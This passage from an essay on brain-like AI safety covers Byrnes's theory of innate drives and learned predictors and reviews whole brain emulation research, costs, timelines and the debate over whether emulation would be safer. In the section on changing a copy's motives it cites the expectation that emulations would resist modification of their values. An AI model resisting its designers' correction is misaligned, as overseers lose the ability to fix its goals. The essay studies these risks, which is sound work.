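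Byrnes also points out that areas of cortex that do very different jobs, such as vision and language, look much alike. This is much easier to explain if they all run roughly the same learning algorithm on different inputs than if each area has to start with its own specialised knowledge. Neuroscientists disagree about how uniform the cortex is.

Byrnes's most unusual argument concerns granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in many combinations before passing them on. The human cerebellum has about 50 billion of them, and the genome contains less than a gigabyte (8 billion bits) of information. Even the whole genome would provide less than a fifth of a bit per cell, too little to specify one yes-or-no choice for each. He infers that the fine wiring is partly random. Genetically identical fruit flies do differ in the wiring of similar cells. If the mixing is random, the signal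 on any given fibre will differ from one animal to the next, so natural selection can't prepare the next layer of connections in advance.

The calculation rules out a genome that specifies each connection individually. The genome could still encode useful structure, because a short rule can generate a long and detailed pattern. The argument from randomness is stronger, but it applies only where granule cells do the mixing. Many areas of the cortex, but not all, have granule cells in a layer that receives input.

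Many scientists would reject Byrnes's hypothesis. He expects opposition from most evolutionary psychologists, including Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who think natural selection gave the mind specialised modules for the problems our ancestors faced. On this view, some of a child's understanding of other people develops under genetic control, as teeth do, so the child doesn't have to build all of it from raw sensory patterns.

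Other researchers compare evolution to pretraining. AI engineers often take a network that has already learned one task and train it further on another, which is much quicker than starting with random connections. Evolution might have given the cortex a useful starting state that experience then adjusts. One obvious reason to expect this is that a young animal with a partly prepared cortex should do better than one that has to learn everything. Byrnes would answer that the brainstem can keep the animal alive while the cortex learns.

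Byrnes says he is confident that the cortex learns from scratch mostly because assuming so has let him explain many facts about the brain and behaviour. This is weaker support than an experiment, because he judges the explanations himself and many are untested. He also finds it hard to tell what most neuroscientists think, since few have asked which parts of the brain learn from scratch. One veteran told him the question sounded too much like the nature-versus-nurture debate, which the field got tired of in the 1990s.

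The dispute affects what an engineer would have to copy. If Byrnes is right, a brain-like AI's learning machinery can start with random connections, and everything specifically human about its motives has to come from the reward function and its upbringing. If the cortex instead starts with some understanding of friends, cheats or fairness, copying only the learning rules and the drives would leave that out, and the same drives might then lead to different goals than they do in people.

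### How a drive could find a learned concept

Suppose the cortex does learn its concepts from scratch. Byrnes imagines that an acquaintance, Rita, makes a remark about politics that implies he is stupid. The remark stings, so some innate reaction has occurred. But to understand the remark, he needed concepts of Rita, politics and insult, all of which he learned during his life. Somehow, activity in the neurons for those concepts has triggered a circuit that the genome built.

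The genome can't directly connect those neurons to the circuit, because it contains no information about Rita, and the neurons that represent "friend" or "insult" differ from one person's cortex to another's. Learning alone doesn't explain the connection either, because learning needs a signal that indicates when the connection is right. Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem, after the more general puzzle of how symbols come to refer to things.

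He proposes that the brain contains learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each one receives signals from many neurons in the cortex and predicts one reaction in the Steering Subsystem, such as flinching, crying or getting goosebumps. The Steering Subsystem then sends back a signal showing whether the reaction occurred, and the predictor strengthens the inputs that would have improved its prediction and weakens those that made it worse.

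A simple learning rule can do this:

Δw = η × (actual reaction − predicted reaction) × input

Suppose a dog bites a child in a neighbour's garden. Two groups of neurons in the child's cortex are active, one for the dog and one for the garden, each with an activity of 1. Their connections to the flinch predictor start at 0, and the learning rate η is 0.5. The child flinches at the bite, a reaction of 1, but the predictor had predicted 0. The error is therefore 1, and both connections rise by 0.5 × 1 × 1, to 0.5.

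The next day the child visits the garden when the dog is away. The predictor predicts a reaction of 0.5 and none occurs, so the garden's connection falls by 0.25, to 0.25. After a second visit without the dog, it falls to 0.125. The dog's connection stays at 0.5, because the neurons for the dog weren't active on those visits. The child now tenses at the sight of the dog, but hardly at all in the garden.

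The genome only had to build a predictor for flinching and connect its output to the circuits that prepare the body for injury, without specifying which neurons would represent the dog. Innate circuits can use that output because it always means "a flinch is coming", whatever concept triggered it. One predictor estimates how rewarding a thought is overall, and is Byrnes's version of the value function. According to Marblestone, Byrnes expects hundreds or thousands of predictors, mostly in and around the striatum.

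The dog is an easy case, because a bite hurts whether or not the child has a concept of dogs. Social drives need some other starting point, and Byrnes uses goslings as an example. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling becomes attached to a prominent object it sees and follows it around. The object is nearly always its mother, but it can be a boot or a box. Byrnes suggests that a crude detector in the gosling's brainstem responds to anything roughly like a mother and trains a predictor to recognise that object in detail. The training stops after the critical period, and from then on the gosling gets a reward for staying close to whatever sets off the predictor.

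A small child's fear of strangers could work in a similar way. In Byrnes's sketch, brainstem circuits use sight, sound and smell to detect that an adult is probably present, but can't tell one adult from another. They produce fear unless the child's predictors indicate that the situation is safe. When the child first meets a stranger, the predictors don't yet indicate safety, so the child is afraid. If the adult stays and plays and nothing bad happens, the fear fades and the predictors learn to associate this person with feeling relaxed, so the child isn't afraid the next time they meet. The child has learned that this particular person is safe, even though the genome specified only a rough detector for adults.

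Byrnes presents both examples as exercises, not as established facts, and says he hasn't read the research on imprinting deeply enough to know whether his account is correct. The general strategy of starting with something crude has independent support. Marblestone describes a 2012 computer model by Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman that starts with a simple detector for one object making another move. The object causing the movement is usually a hand, so the model learns to recognise hands. It then learns to tell where a person is looking, using the assumption that eyes tend to look towards hands.

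Unlike a gosling's predictor, a parent's can't stop learning, because a baby turns into a teenager who looks and behaves quite differently, and the parent has to keep loving the child. The parent's concepts also change over the years. If a predictor depends on certain neurons and those neurons come to represent something else, the old attachment could fade or move to the wrong thing. The problem would probably be worse in an AI that learned quickly, because its concepts might change faster than its predictors could adjust.

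Researchers don't yet have even a rough explanation they trust for more complicated motives. In a summary of the open problems, Byrnes says he has no good answer for which reward function would produce a desire for revenge, a sense of fairness or a wish to spend time with the popular children. He expects the answers to be far more convoluted than anything in the literature. He also considers that there may be no answer, in which case his assumption about learning from scratch would be wrong.

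### Laughter

Byrnes has worked out one human reaction, laughter, in more detail. *A Theory of Laughter* starts from the old idea that laughter signals play. Young animals practise fighting and fleeing by playing, and a play-fight can easily become a real one, so both animals benefit from a signal that the fight isn't serious. Rats chirp at about 50 kHz, too high for people to hear, when they play or when someone tickles them. *“Laughing” Rats and the Evolutionary Antecedents of Human Joy?* (2003) gives a dozen reasons to think these chirps are related to human laughter.

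Byrnes proposes that an innate circuit produces laughter when it receives some evidence of danger, stronger evidence of safety, and evidence that other people are around. Tickling fits this rule well. An unexpected touch on the neck is slightly alarming, but you know a friend is doing it. You can't tickle yourself because your own touch doesn't startle you, and someone who is truly frightened of the person tickling them will scream instead of laughing.

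Adults also laugh at remarks, which a brainstem circuit can't understand. In Byrnes's account, learned predictors connect the remarks to the circuit. A conversation can be mildly threatening because it is embarrassing, confusing or close to a taboo, and adults have learned to expect the same bodily alarm from such a conversation as from a sudden touch. Most remarks that people laugh at aren't jokes. When the psychologist Robert Provine had assistants note what people said just before somebody laughed, they rated only 10% to 20% of the comments as even remotely funny.

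The rule is simple and explains a lot, but it is hard to refute. If someone laughs in a situation the rule excludes, Byrnes can reply that the innate signals for danger and safety don't exactly match the English words, or that another signal, such as anger, interfered. He concedes that critics could fairly accuse him of making the theory unfalsifiable. To test it properly, researchers would have to find the circuit and identify its inputs.

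Marblestone's claim that researchers have already found these circuits in tickled rats goes too far. Medical Xpress' *Researchers tickle rats to identify part of the brain critical for laughter* (2023) describes an experiment in which scientists got rats used to a human playmate, tickled them and measured their squeaks and brain activity. The results pointed to the periaqueductal grey, as did the account in Smithsonian Magazine's *Tickling Rats Reveals a Brain Region Linked to Laughter and Play*. This structure is in the midbrain, not the hypothalamus, where Marblestone says Byrnes places the circuit. It still belongs to the Steering Subsystem, but it also helps turn signals from elsewhere into behaviour, so the region that produces the laughter may not be the one that weighs danger against safety.

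There is also some evidence that the hypothalamus is involved in laughter. BrainFacts' *No Laughing (Gray) Matter* notes that people who have seizures of laughter often have damage there, though some have it at the front of the brain or in the temporal lobes. Byrnes says he can't identify the neurons and suspects nobody has studied them yet.

### Birdsong

Songbirds provide firmer evidence that innate rewards can depend on learned information. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Marblestone describes recordings in which the young bird's dopamine neurons responded to whether a note it sang was closer to the memorised song or further from it. Without food or any other outside reward, the bird's brain compared the note with a memory and produced a teaching signal from the difference.

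The bird's errors produce a strong response in the dopamine neurons when it practises alone, but the same circuits suppress that response when it sings to a potential mate, so it performs the song without correcting it.

The recordings show that the reward depends on a learned memory and on the social situation, but not that a Thought Assessor in the bird's brain produces this dependence. Marblestone suggests that the bird first learns to judge how well a sound matches the tutor's song and then uses that judgement to train its singing, but other arrangements could produce the same dopamine signals.

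This complicates the idea that a designer could replace the human reward function with a few lines of code. If human social rewards work like the songbird's, part of the reward function doesn't exist until the brain has learned something. Two birds with the same genes but different tutors would get rewards for different songs. A designer who copied the innate part exactly would still have to give the AI the right examples to learn from.

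### Can intelligence do without the social drives?

Byrnes bases his case for separating intelligence from social drives on people whose social drives are unusual. He mentions high-functioning sociopaths, people with autism, people with schizophrenia, and a patient known as SM, who has no amygdala and largely lacks negative social emotions. Their social feelings differ greatly, but they all have general intelligence.

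Psychopaths can also understand morality without being moved by it. Byrnes cites Jon Ronson's book *The Psychopath Test*, which describes attempts to teach psychopaths empathy. The psychopaths got better at faking it, and one teacher called the class "a finishing school for them". This is only an anecdote, but it is an example of people learning about others' feelings without coming to care about them.

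SM's case is evidence that intelligence can survive the loss of some learned links between situations and innate reactions, but not necessarily the loss of the innate drives themselves. Byrnes places the amygdala in the Learning Subsystem, so on his theory SM has lost some of those links. Her hypothalamus and brainstem, which should contain the drives, may be intact.

The other cases have a similar limit. Byrnes thinks psychopaths and autistic people have much the same social circuits as everyone else, but at different strengths, and that some may be too weak to notice. Even a very weak drive might be enough to interest a baby in people. All these people also grew up among others with more typical drives, who talked to them and taught them, so their cases can't show whether a group of minds without any social drives could develop language or science.

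Still, an individual can reason well with very weak feelings of warmth, guilt and loyalty, and nobody has identified an intellectual task that requires them. A brain-like AI would probably work without them too, provided that it had some other reason to pay attention to people and what they say. We therefore can't assume that a capable brain-like AI would be kind by default.

### Hawkins's harmless cortex

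Jeff Hawkins divides the brain in a similar way and finds this reassuring, because he thinks that the cortex has no goals of its own and that dangerous urges come from older parts of the brain.

Byrnes replied that nobody plans to build only a cortex. Developers want systems that invent things and run projects, so they will have to add some source of motivation. The safety of the whole system then depends on that source, which Hawkins leaves out.

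Byrnes also thinks Hawkins divides human motives wrongly. Hawkins tends to attribute hunger and lust to the old brain, and the wish to understand the universe to the cortex. But if the cortex has no goals, noble goals can't originate there either. *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* uses the example of MuZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go by learning from a reward function. If that function always returned zero, MuZero would make random moves forever and would never start pursuing justice. Byrnes concludes that compassion and the love of truth come from innate drives, as hunger does, but less directly.

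The example is convincing for systems that get their motives from reward. Language models may be an exception, because learning to predict what people write can make them behave in recognisably human ways before anyone has rewarded them. A cortex that predicted human behaviour might do something similar if its predictions controlled its actions. Byrnes accepts that such imitation works in language models, but says that nothing in biology learns this way. People imitate others because they want to, and that desire must itself have a source. If he is right, an AI modelled on the brain won't pick up human values just by observing people.

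### Which part will science understand first?

Byrnes fears that capable brain-like AI will arrive before kind brain-like AI because he thinks one of the two subsystems is harder to copy than the other.

Byrnes expects the learning part to be easier than it looks, because nobody has to understand everything a brain has learned. A trained artificial network is extremely complicated, but its designers wrote only the fairly short procedure that trained it. Byrnes thinks the brain's learning procedure must also be fairly simple. He argues that people invented quantum mechanics, which has nothing to do with the problems their ancestors faced, so the procedure must rely on very general regularities, such as that patterns recur and that things are made of other things.

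Engineers could also copy some of the complicated details without understanding them. One study divided the human cortex into 180 areas, and engineers could take the connections between them from the neuroscience literature. They could leave out other details, since some people born without a cerebellum live independently and hold jobs, and infants sometimes recover fully from brain damage.

The drives that an AI needs to become intelligent look manageable too. AI researchers have studied curiosity for years, and a program that detects human speech is very easy to write. Byrnes thinks a competent researcher might get these drives right after a couple of tries, though he says doing so could also be very hard.

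Human social drives offer no such shortcut. Each one is a particular product of evolution, so learning how hunger works reveals little about how guilt works. Most neuroscientists study the cortex, and Byrnes complains that they neglect the hypothalamus and brainstem. Liu and colleagues needed a long series of experiments to trace one fairly simple drive in mice, using methods that nobody can use on healthy people. Researchers can check a learning algorithm by testing whether it learns, but they have no equally quick test for whether a copied circuit has made an AI care about anyone.

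This order isn't certain. Neuroscientists still disagree about how the cortex changes its synapses, whereas they can already switch several innate drives on and off in mice. But engineers don't have to wait for that dispute to end, because they can train networks by backpropagation. They have no comparable substitute for the circuits behind sympathy. Byrnes doesn't rule out that copying the learning part could take as little as five years or as long as a hundred.

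Marblestone suggests comparing the steering circuits of closely related species whose members treat each other differently. If one species forms lasting bonds and its near relative doesn't, the differences between their circuits might show what produces the bond. He thinks this would take very large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years. In the meantime, Byrnes would like researchers to stop working out the details of the brain's learning algorithms until safety research has made much more progress. Few researchers seem likely to agree, since that work could help explain learning disorders and memory loss.

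## Copying a brain instead of understanding it

Brain emulation might make it less important to settle how the cortex learns or where sympathy comes from. People can copy a computer program without knowing how it works, and they might be able to copy a brain without understanding it either.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation matches what a brain does by any means, while an emulation does so by reproducing the same internal causes at a chosen level of detail. The difference matters for goals because two systems can behave alike in every test and still have different goals. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a 2026 essay, compares a weather forecast with a Nintendo 64 emulator. The forecast is fairly good for next week but poor beyond that because its equations only approximate the atmosphere. The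 emulator runs a game as the original console would because it reproduces the logic of the console's hardware.

Zanichelli and colleagues also set a minimum standard for an emulation. It has to include nearly all of the brain's neurons, with an accurate map of their synapses, represent the differences between types of cell, and run on the timescale of individual pulses. It can treat each neuron as a single point with no branches, and it doesn't have to learn. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, asks for more, including hormones, some cells other than neurons, and the changes in wiring that come with experience. No existing model has all of these.

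### Scanning the structure

To map a brain, researchers preserve it, cut it into very thin slices and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, but it sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two into one, and people have to find and correct these mistakes. A fruit fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes to check. A mouse neuron, which is much larger and has more branches, can take 40 hours. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, so checking all of them at that rate would take 2.8 billion hours, or 1.4 million years of full-time work.

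Schons estimates that the cost of mapping a brain's connections has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome, published in 1986, to about $100 per neuron for recent projects on small animals. In rodents, just checking the map still costs about $1,000 per neuron. To map a whole brain for a billion dollars, researchers would have to cut the total to about $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent per neuron for a human.

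Software may provide much of the saving. Google's PATHFINDER is trained on the shapes of real neurons, so it can reject implausible joins, and it cuts human checking by a factor of about 80. Another method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue with a gel until an ordinary light microscope can show the synapses. It also lets researchers stain particular molecules, which electron microscopes mostly can't distinguish. Schons now thinks a complete mouse map could take about five years and cost $100 million. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that it would take up to 17 years and that checking alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* also gives a longer estimate than Schons's, reporting that researchers expect it to take another 10 to 15 years.

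### Working out what each part does

A map of synapses leaves out much of what a model needs. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) lists some of the missing numbers, such as how much current each synapse passes, how long the signal takes, and how readily each neuron fires. Researchers can get these by recording from living neurons and adjusting the model until it matches the recordings.

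Nobody has yet recorded from a whole brain at the level of single neurons. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the best recordings cover about 80% of the brain of a larval zebrafish and about half the neurons of a worm that has only 300. Most of these recordings take between 1 and 30 images a second, too few to catch every pulse.

Larger brains are much harder to record. By Schons's figures, the best optical methods can record a million cells about 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements a second. Recording each of a mouse's 70 million neurons 200 times a second would take 14 billion measurements a second, 700 times as many. A human brain would need 17.2 trillion, 860,000 times as many. Light also can't reach deep into a large brain. Schons doesn't expect whole-brain recordings from mammals in the near future, though he does expect the mapping problem to be largely solved.

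Researchers would therefore have to infer what most neurons in a human brain do from their shape, connections and molecules. Schons calls this approach speculative and says surprisingly few people have explored it. Eth doubts that scans of dead tissue can ever be enough, because neurons use around 200 less common signalling chemicals as well as the ten or so common ones, and process information inside their branches and synapses. He thinks emulation will probably need tiny probes that can record these processes in a living brain. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in 2008 that automated slicing combined with laboratory experiments on neurons could be enough. Neither approach has yet produced a successful emulation, and researchers don't agree on how much detail one would need.

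Copying a brain still takes a good deal of understanding. The people building the copy have to know how each type of neuron in a circuit turns its inputs into pulses, though they don't have to know why that circuit produces loyalty.

### What the fly models predicted

The fruit fly has provided the best tests so far. In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published a complete map of a female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Shiu and colleagues (2024) turned this map into a working model in about the simplest way possible. They gave every neuron the same threshold and timing, and set the strength of each connection by the rule

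strength = c × number of synapses × (+1 or −1)

The last term is +1 for a connection that excites the receiving neuron and −1 for one that inhibits it. The constant c is the same for the whole brain, and the team chose it by trial and error. Suppose c is 0.5 and a neuron fires when its input reaches 7. Twenty active excitatory synapses add 10 and eight active inhibitory ones subtract 4, so the total is 6 and the neuron doesn't fire, though it would without the inhibition.

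The team then activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and let the activity spread. The model's activity resembled recordings from real flies reasonably well, and the team used it to identify pathways involved in feeding and grooming. Nobody had programmed those responses, so this is good evidence that wiring alone determines a lot of what a fly's brain does. But Schons points out that the team silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering with feeding, and the model can't learn. Success with flies also may not carry over to people. Mineault notes that wiring is very similar from one fly to the next and directly produces much of their behaviour, whereas much more depends on learning in the mammalian cortex.

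Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) found a different way to fill in the missing numbers. Macke, a member of the team, told Michigan Public (2024) that a connectome shows the routes information could take but not which one the brain uses. The team built an artificial network with the wiring of the fly's visual system and set the unknown properties of its neurons by training it to detect moving objects in videos. The network then predicted each neuron's activity, and its predictions matched recordings from living flies across dozens of experiments.

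Here the researchers used the wiring and a guess about the circuit's purpose to predict the neurons' activity. Their guess was a good one for motion vision. Ila Fiete, a neuroscientist at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that the challenge is to do this for a whole brain, where nobody knows what most circuits do. An engineer can train a visual circuit on videos, but there is no obvious task for training the circuits behind a person's ambition or sense of duty.

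### Giving the model a body

An emulated brain also needs a simulated body and surroundings, because without them it has nothing to see and no way to act. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video that showed a virtual fly walking, grooming and eating, alongside a display of the fly's brain activity. The company's chief executive wrote that it had uploaded a fruit fly.

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* describes what the system did. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activated sensory neurons in Shiu's brain model. The model ran for 15 milliseconds, then Eon's software read the activity of a few hand-picked neurons and translated it into commands such as "turn left" or "groom". A body model that already knew how to walk and groom carried them out. In a real fly, that is done by about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal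 cord, and Eon's system included none of them. A short script that made the body groom when dusty and eat when it found sugar would have produced much the same video. Eon had disclosed most of this in a blog post, but far fewer people saw the post than the video.

Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, answered Eon with a demonstration. Brunton's team connected a network based on a worm's connectome to a virtual fly's body and trained the combination until the worm's wiring could control the fly, according to The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models*. A worm has no legs, so the fly's walking must have come from the training. Peer reviewers of the resulting paper, *The digital sphinx*, welcomed it as an answer to sensational claims but thought it overstated how complete connectome data are. Realistic movement doesn't require a connectome.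 Scientists at Janelia, a research campus in Virginia, and Google DeepMind had already made a virtual fly walk and fly by training an ordinary artificial network to imitate real flies.

The next map made better tests possible because it includes the nerve cord. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, September 2026) maps 166,700 neurons. People online soon posted demonstrations of virtual flies playing video games. Mineault found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could examine had no full loop from sensation to movement. One virtual fly that seemed to play a rhythm game had been trained on a single song and hardly used what it saw.

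A more serious model followed in November at the annual meeting of the Society for Neuroscience. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026), a report in China Science Daily, describes how a group including Mason McGill of Janelia joined a digital fly's body to a map of the nerve cord. They connected each of the 96 leg muscles to the neurons that make it contract, and thousands of bristles and other sensors to the neurons that carry their signals. When they prompted the fly to walk left or right, a group of neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord became active in a pattern like the one in living flies. Artificially activating those neurons while the fly walked forward made it turn.

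This is better evidence than Eon's video, because the researchers compared activity inside the model with activity inside real flies. They also used machine learning to build the model, so their simulated fly's ability to walk doesn't show that the wiring alone can produce walking. The match in the steering neurons is more informative than the walking.

### Fish, mice and people

Maps and recordings are most useful when they come from the same animal, because modellers can then check whether a model built from the wiring predicts what that animal's neurons did. Researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded about 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish as it performed tasks, then scanned its brain with an electron microscope. Schons says this took hundreds of attempts, and in 2026 the team was still correcting the map. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019.

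The MICrONS project, which published its main results in 2025, did something similar for one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. The volume contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, but it is less than 0.25% of the mouse's brain. The largest piece of human brain mapped in similar detail is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole.

In 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai ran a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain, on about 14,000 graphics processors. Simulating five minutes of brain activity took ten hours. The team estimated the wiring from an MRI scan, which can't show individual cells, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The simulation therefore tested computing capacity more than it reproduced anyone's mind. It suggests that hardware isn't the main obstacle, and the summary of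 *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025) names experimental data as the main barrier.

Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fly or a larval fish in three to eight years. If that succeeds, he thinks the first convincing mouse emulation could come in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and the first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these estimates optimistic and says the costs could be ten times higher and the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer. The Allen Institute in Seattle, whose scientist Anton Arkhipov worked on the same report, also puts human emulation a few decades away.

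### Choosing a person instead of a goal

A faithful emulation starts with the motives of the person scanned, so its designer would choose its goals by choosing whom to scan instead of writing a reward function. The designer could choose any goal that some suitable person already has, but control would be limited because that person's other motives would come with it. An emulated engineer might gladly design a better solar cell, but would also care about friends, reputation and staying alive, and might eventually want to stop working.

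Eth is fairly optimistic about whom people would choose to upload. He argues that more people would want to upload someone much more ethical than themselves than would want to upload someone much less ethical, especially while the technology was new and the public was debating it. Psychologists could screen candidates, since they know far more about human personalities than about the minds of AIs built from scratch. But Eth also discusses the economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, which describes a world where emulations do almost all the work. Employers in that world copy whoever is most profitable, and this could easily outweigh any preference for kind people.

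The scanning methods closest to working destroy the brain, so the volunteer would also have to die or already be dead. That would limit who could volunteer, perhaps to people near the end of their lives or with unusual views about survival.

A more basic problem is that the first human emulation may not be a copy of any one person. Schons expects that no single brain will provide enough data, so researchers will combine data from many and produce a generic human brain without a particular person's memories or personality. It would have no record of good behaviour to check, and there would be no reason to expect its character to be the average of its donors'. Eth places a generic brain somewhere between emulation and brain-like AI, so his reasons for expecting emulations to be safe would also apply less strongly to it.

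### A copy that learns slightly wrongly

Even a perfect scan of a person's brain records only a single moment. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026) estimates that such a scan would contain about 2 petabytes of information (1.7 × 10¹⁶ bits), allowing 100 bits for each of the brain's 170 trillion synapses. An emulation also needs rules for how neurons and synapses behave over time, which the scan leaves out. According to the essay, the rules for how neurons respond over milliseconds are fairly well understood, but the rules for how synapses change over hours and days are the critical uncertainty. Most existing models omit these slower rules, so their synapses never change. A human emulation with the same omission might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't form new memories.

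For a designer who cares about goals, a copy that learns by slightly wrong rules may be worse than one that doesn't learn at all. Antidepressants change how people process emotion, and tranquillisers such as benzodiazepines impair memory. A difference of one amino acid in the enzyme COMT measurably affects how people think. By contrast, people who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak. The essay infers that an emulation with slightly wrong rules for changing its synapses would still talk sensibly but would gradually become different from the original person, as someone might after taking a drug for years. Even if it passed an interview on its first day, its priorities could be different a year later.

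Nobody can yet measure these rules directly in a living brain. Researchers would have to examine the same synapse repeatedly over several days, but the most detailed methods destroy the tissue. They could instead grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them and examine them at different times. The essay's estimate is about $100 million for a million such measurements and $5 billion to $10 billion for a hundred million. Nobody knows how many measurements are needed, or whether neurons in a dish change in the same way as neurons in a brain.

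### Changing the copy's motives

Suppose all of this worked, and the designer wanted the emulated person to be a little less ambitious. Any change would be easy to make, because every synapse is a number in a computer, but the designer would still have to know which numbers to change. Copying was supposed to make that kind of knowledge unnecessary. In an emulation of one of Liu and colleagues' lonely mice, for example, an engineer could turn off the isolation cells by typing a command, but only because Liu's team had already found those cells.

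An emulation would make that knowledge easier to get. Researchers could run the same experiment thousands of times from the same starting point and record every neuron, which is impossible with a living animal. If the emulation were of a human, they would have to decide whether they were experimenting on a person. Emulations might also resist being changed. Eth notes that every modification risks a change in values, and expects emulations to avoid modifying themselves into people they wouldn't want to be. That would help preserve a good person's values, but it would also hinder designers who wanted to replace an emulation's motives.

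### When copying only half succeeds

To build an emulation, researchers have to find out a great deal about how neurons compute and learn. Well before they could copy a whole person, someone might use part of that knowledge to build a brain-like AI without human compassion. Such an AI would be at the low point of Eth's J-shaped curve of safety. Because of this risk, Bostrom argues that it might be better to promote AI built from scratch, even if emulation would be safer.

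Bostrom's second reason is that developing emulation first would put humanity through two dangerous transitions instead of one. AI built from scratch will eventually be more powerful than any emulation, because it doesn't have to keep the brain's design, so humanity would still have to get through its arrival later. Eth replies that emulations would make the second transition safer, because a team of able and ethical emulated people who thought much faster than the rest of us would have a better chance of building safe AI than we do. Eth also thinks an unsafe emulation would do less harm than an unsafe AI built from scratch, since the brain's messy design would make it hard for an emulation to improve itself quickly.

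An example with invented numbers shows how the two arguments interact. Suppose AI built from scratch brings a 20% risk of catastrophe if ordinary humans build it, and the arrival of emulations brings a 5% risk. Then emulation first is safer only if emulations can cut the later risk from 20% to below about 16%, since the chance of avoiding catastrophe at both stages would then be 0.95 × 0.84, or about 80%. That seems a modest requirement. But suppose there is also a 30% chance that an emulation project produces brain-like AI instead, with a 40% risk of catastrophe. To make up for that, emulations would have to cut the later risk to below 7%. Nobody knows the real numbers, but in this example the chance of producing brain-like AI instead matters more than the risk from emulations themselves.

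Eth proposes speeding up technologies that help emulation more than brain-like AI. He recommends tiny neural probes, because emulating a brain requires details inside the cell that someone borrowing the brain's general principles can ignore. This could backfire, since Eth accepts that the probes would also bring brain-like AI closer, but he hopes they would speed up emulation more.

### Would emulation come in time?

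Eth wrote in 2017, when it was easier to imagine that brain emulation might arrive before human-level AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that this is now very unlikely. It estimates that human-level AI will arrive within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, while even optimistic forecasts for human emulation start in the 2040s.

Very capable AI could speed up emulation research, but much of the work is physical. The essay allows 3 to 12 months to work out the rules by which neurons change, another 2 to 4 to test the method on a mouse, and 2 to 4 to scan a human brain. These steps mostly have to happen in sequence, so the total is 7 to 20 months if nothing goes badly wrong. By then, several newer generations of AI could have followed the one that helped with the research.

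The essay also weakens Eth's case that emulations would help with the second transition. Eth cites Hanson's estimate that emulations might typically think about 1,000 times faster than people. The 2026 essay puts the limit for early ones at about five times human speed, and estimates that each would need 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. Even at the lowest price and the highest speed, an hour's worth of human thinking would cost $4,000. A thousand copies of one trusted researcher would need 10 million to 40 million chips. These figures could fall far if engineers found that much of the biological detail was unnecessary, but the same chips could meanwhile run a great many ordinary AI systems.

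According to the essay, emulation could matter in one situation: if governments agreed to stop developing more powerful AI, and the agreement lasted long enough to finish and test an emulation. The essay describes this as unlikely and argues that emulations probably wouldn't be more trustworthy than AI anyway. Schons has also become less sure that emulation would help with safety. He took up the subject hoping that AI with human patterns of thought might share human values, but now puts more weight on the benefits for science and medicine.

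These objections are about timing and cost. They suggest that people will have to choose the goals of other kinds of AI before emulation is available, but they don't show that emulation is a bad way to get a human-level AI with decent goals.

### Could the research do more harm than good?

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* develops Bostrom's worry about partial success. It argues that if a project ever produced a true human emulation, it must have had some dangerous abilities within reach well before that, which others could use to build AI. Some parts of the brain are much harder to copy than others, so research would probably spend years at a stage where it helped AI developers but not safety.

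The post also objects to filling gaps in the data with machine learning, which is how Lappalainen's team found its missing numbers. This works well for a fly's vision. In a human emulation, each gap filled this way would replace something human with something that merely performs well. The result might behave just like a person for thirty seconds, then slowly become less like one as its non-human learning took over. The safety of emulation rests on the copy being human, so the project would give up its main advantage to finish sooner.

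In the comments, Byrnes agrees with this about projects that aim at complete emulation, but he defends mapping the brain because he thinks copying a brain without understanding it is impractical. He says even the fastest modern computer can't simulate every transistor in the original 1972 Pong machine in real time, so anyone who wants a usable copy of the game has to work out its logic. He also thinks a whole-brain map would reveal little new about how the cortex learns, because the cortex repeats similar circuits, which small studies have already examined closely.

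Byrnes describes the hypothalamus and brainstem, by contrast, as a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, each doing its own job, and estimates that researchers characterise about ten a year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A map could show which groups to study first. He thinks what these groups do is important for giving AI good motives but almost irrelevant to making it capable. The post's author replies that the argument was never mainly about mapping, but doubts that research can find a way to keep an AI's goals stable while avoiding the question of how intelligence works.

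The fly maps suggest what Byrnes could hope for. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* reports that just under 5% of neurons in the male brain are found only in males or differ between the sexes, and that 12% of the male's neurons show differences in wiring. Males and females behave differently in courtship, so those neurons are a sensible place to look for the drives behind it. A biologist who started there could ignore most of the brain, but would still have to switch the remaining neurons on and off to find out what each makes a fly want.

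## What a complete model of a brain would leave unexplained

A model that correctly predicted every pulse of every neuron in someone's brain would be enough for an emulation. To give an AI different goals, engineers would also have to know which parts of the model to change and what goals the system would have afterwards.

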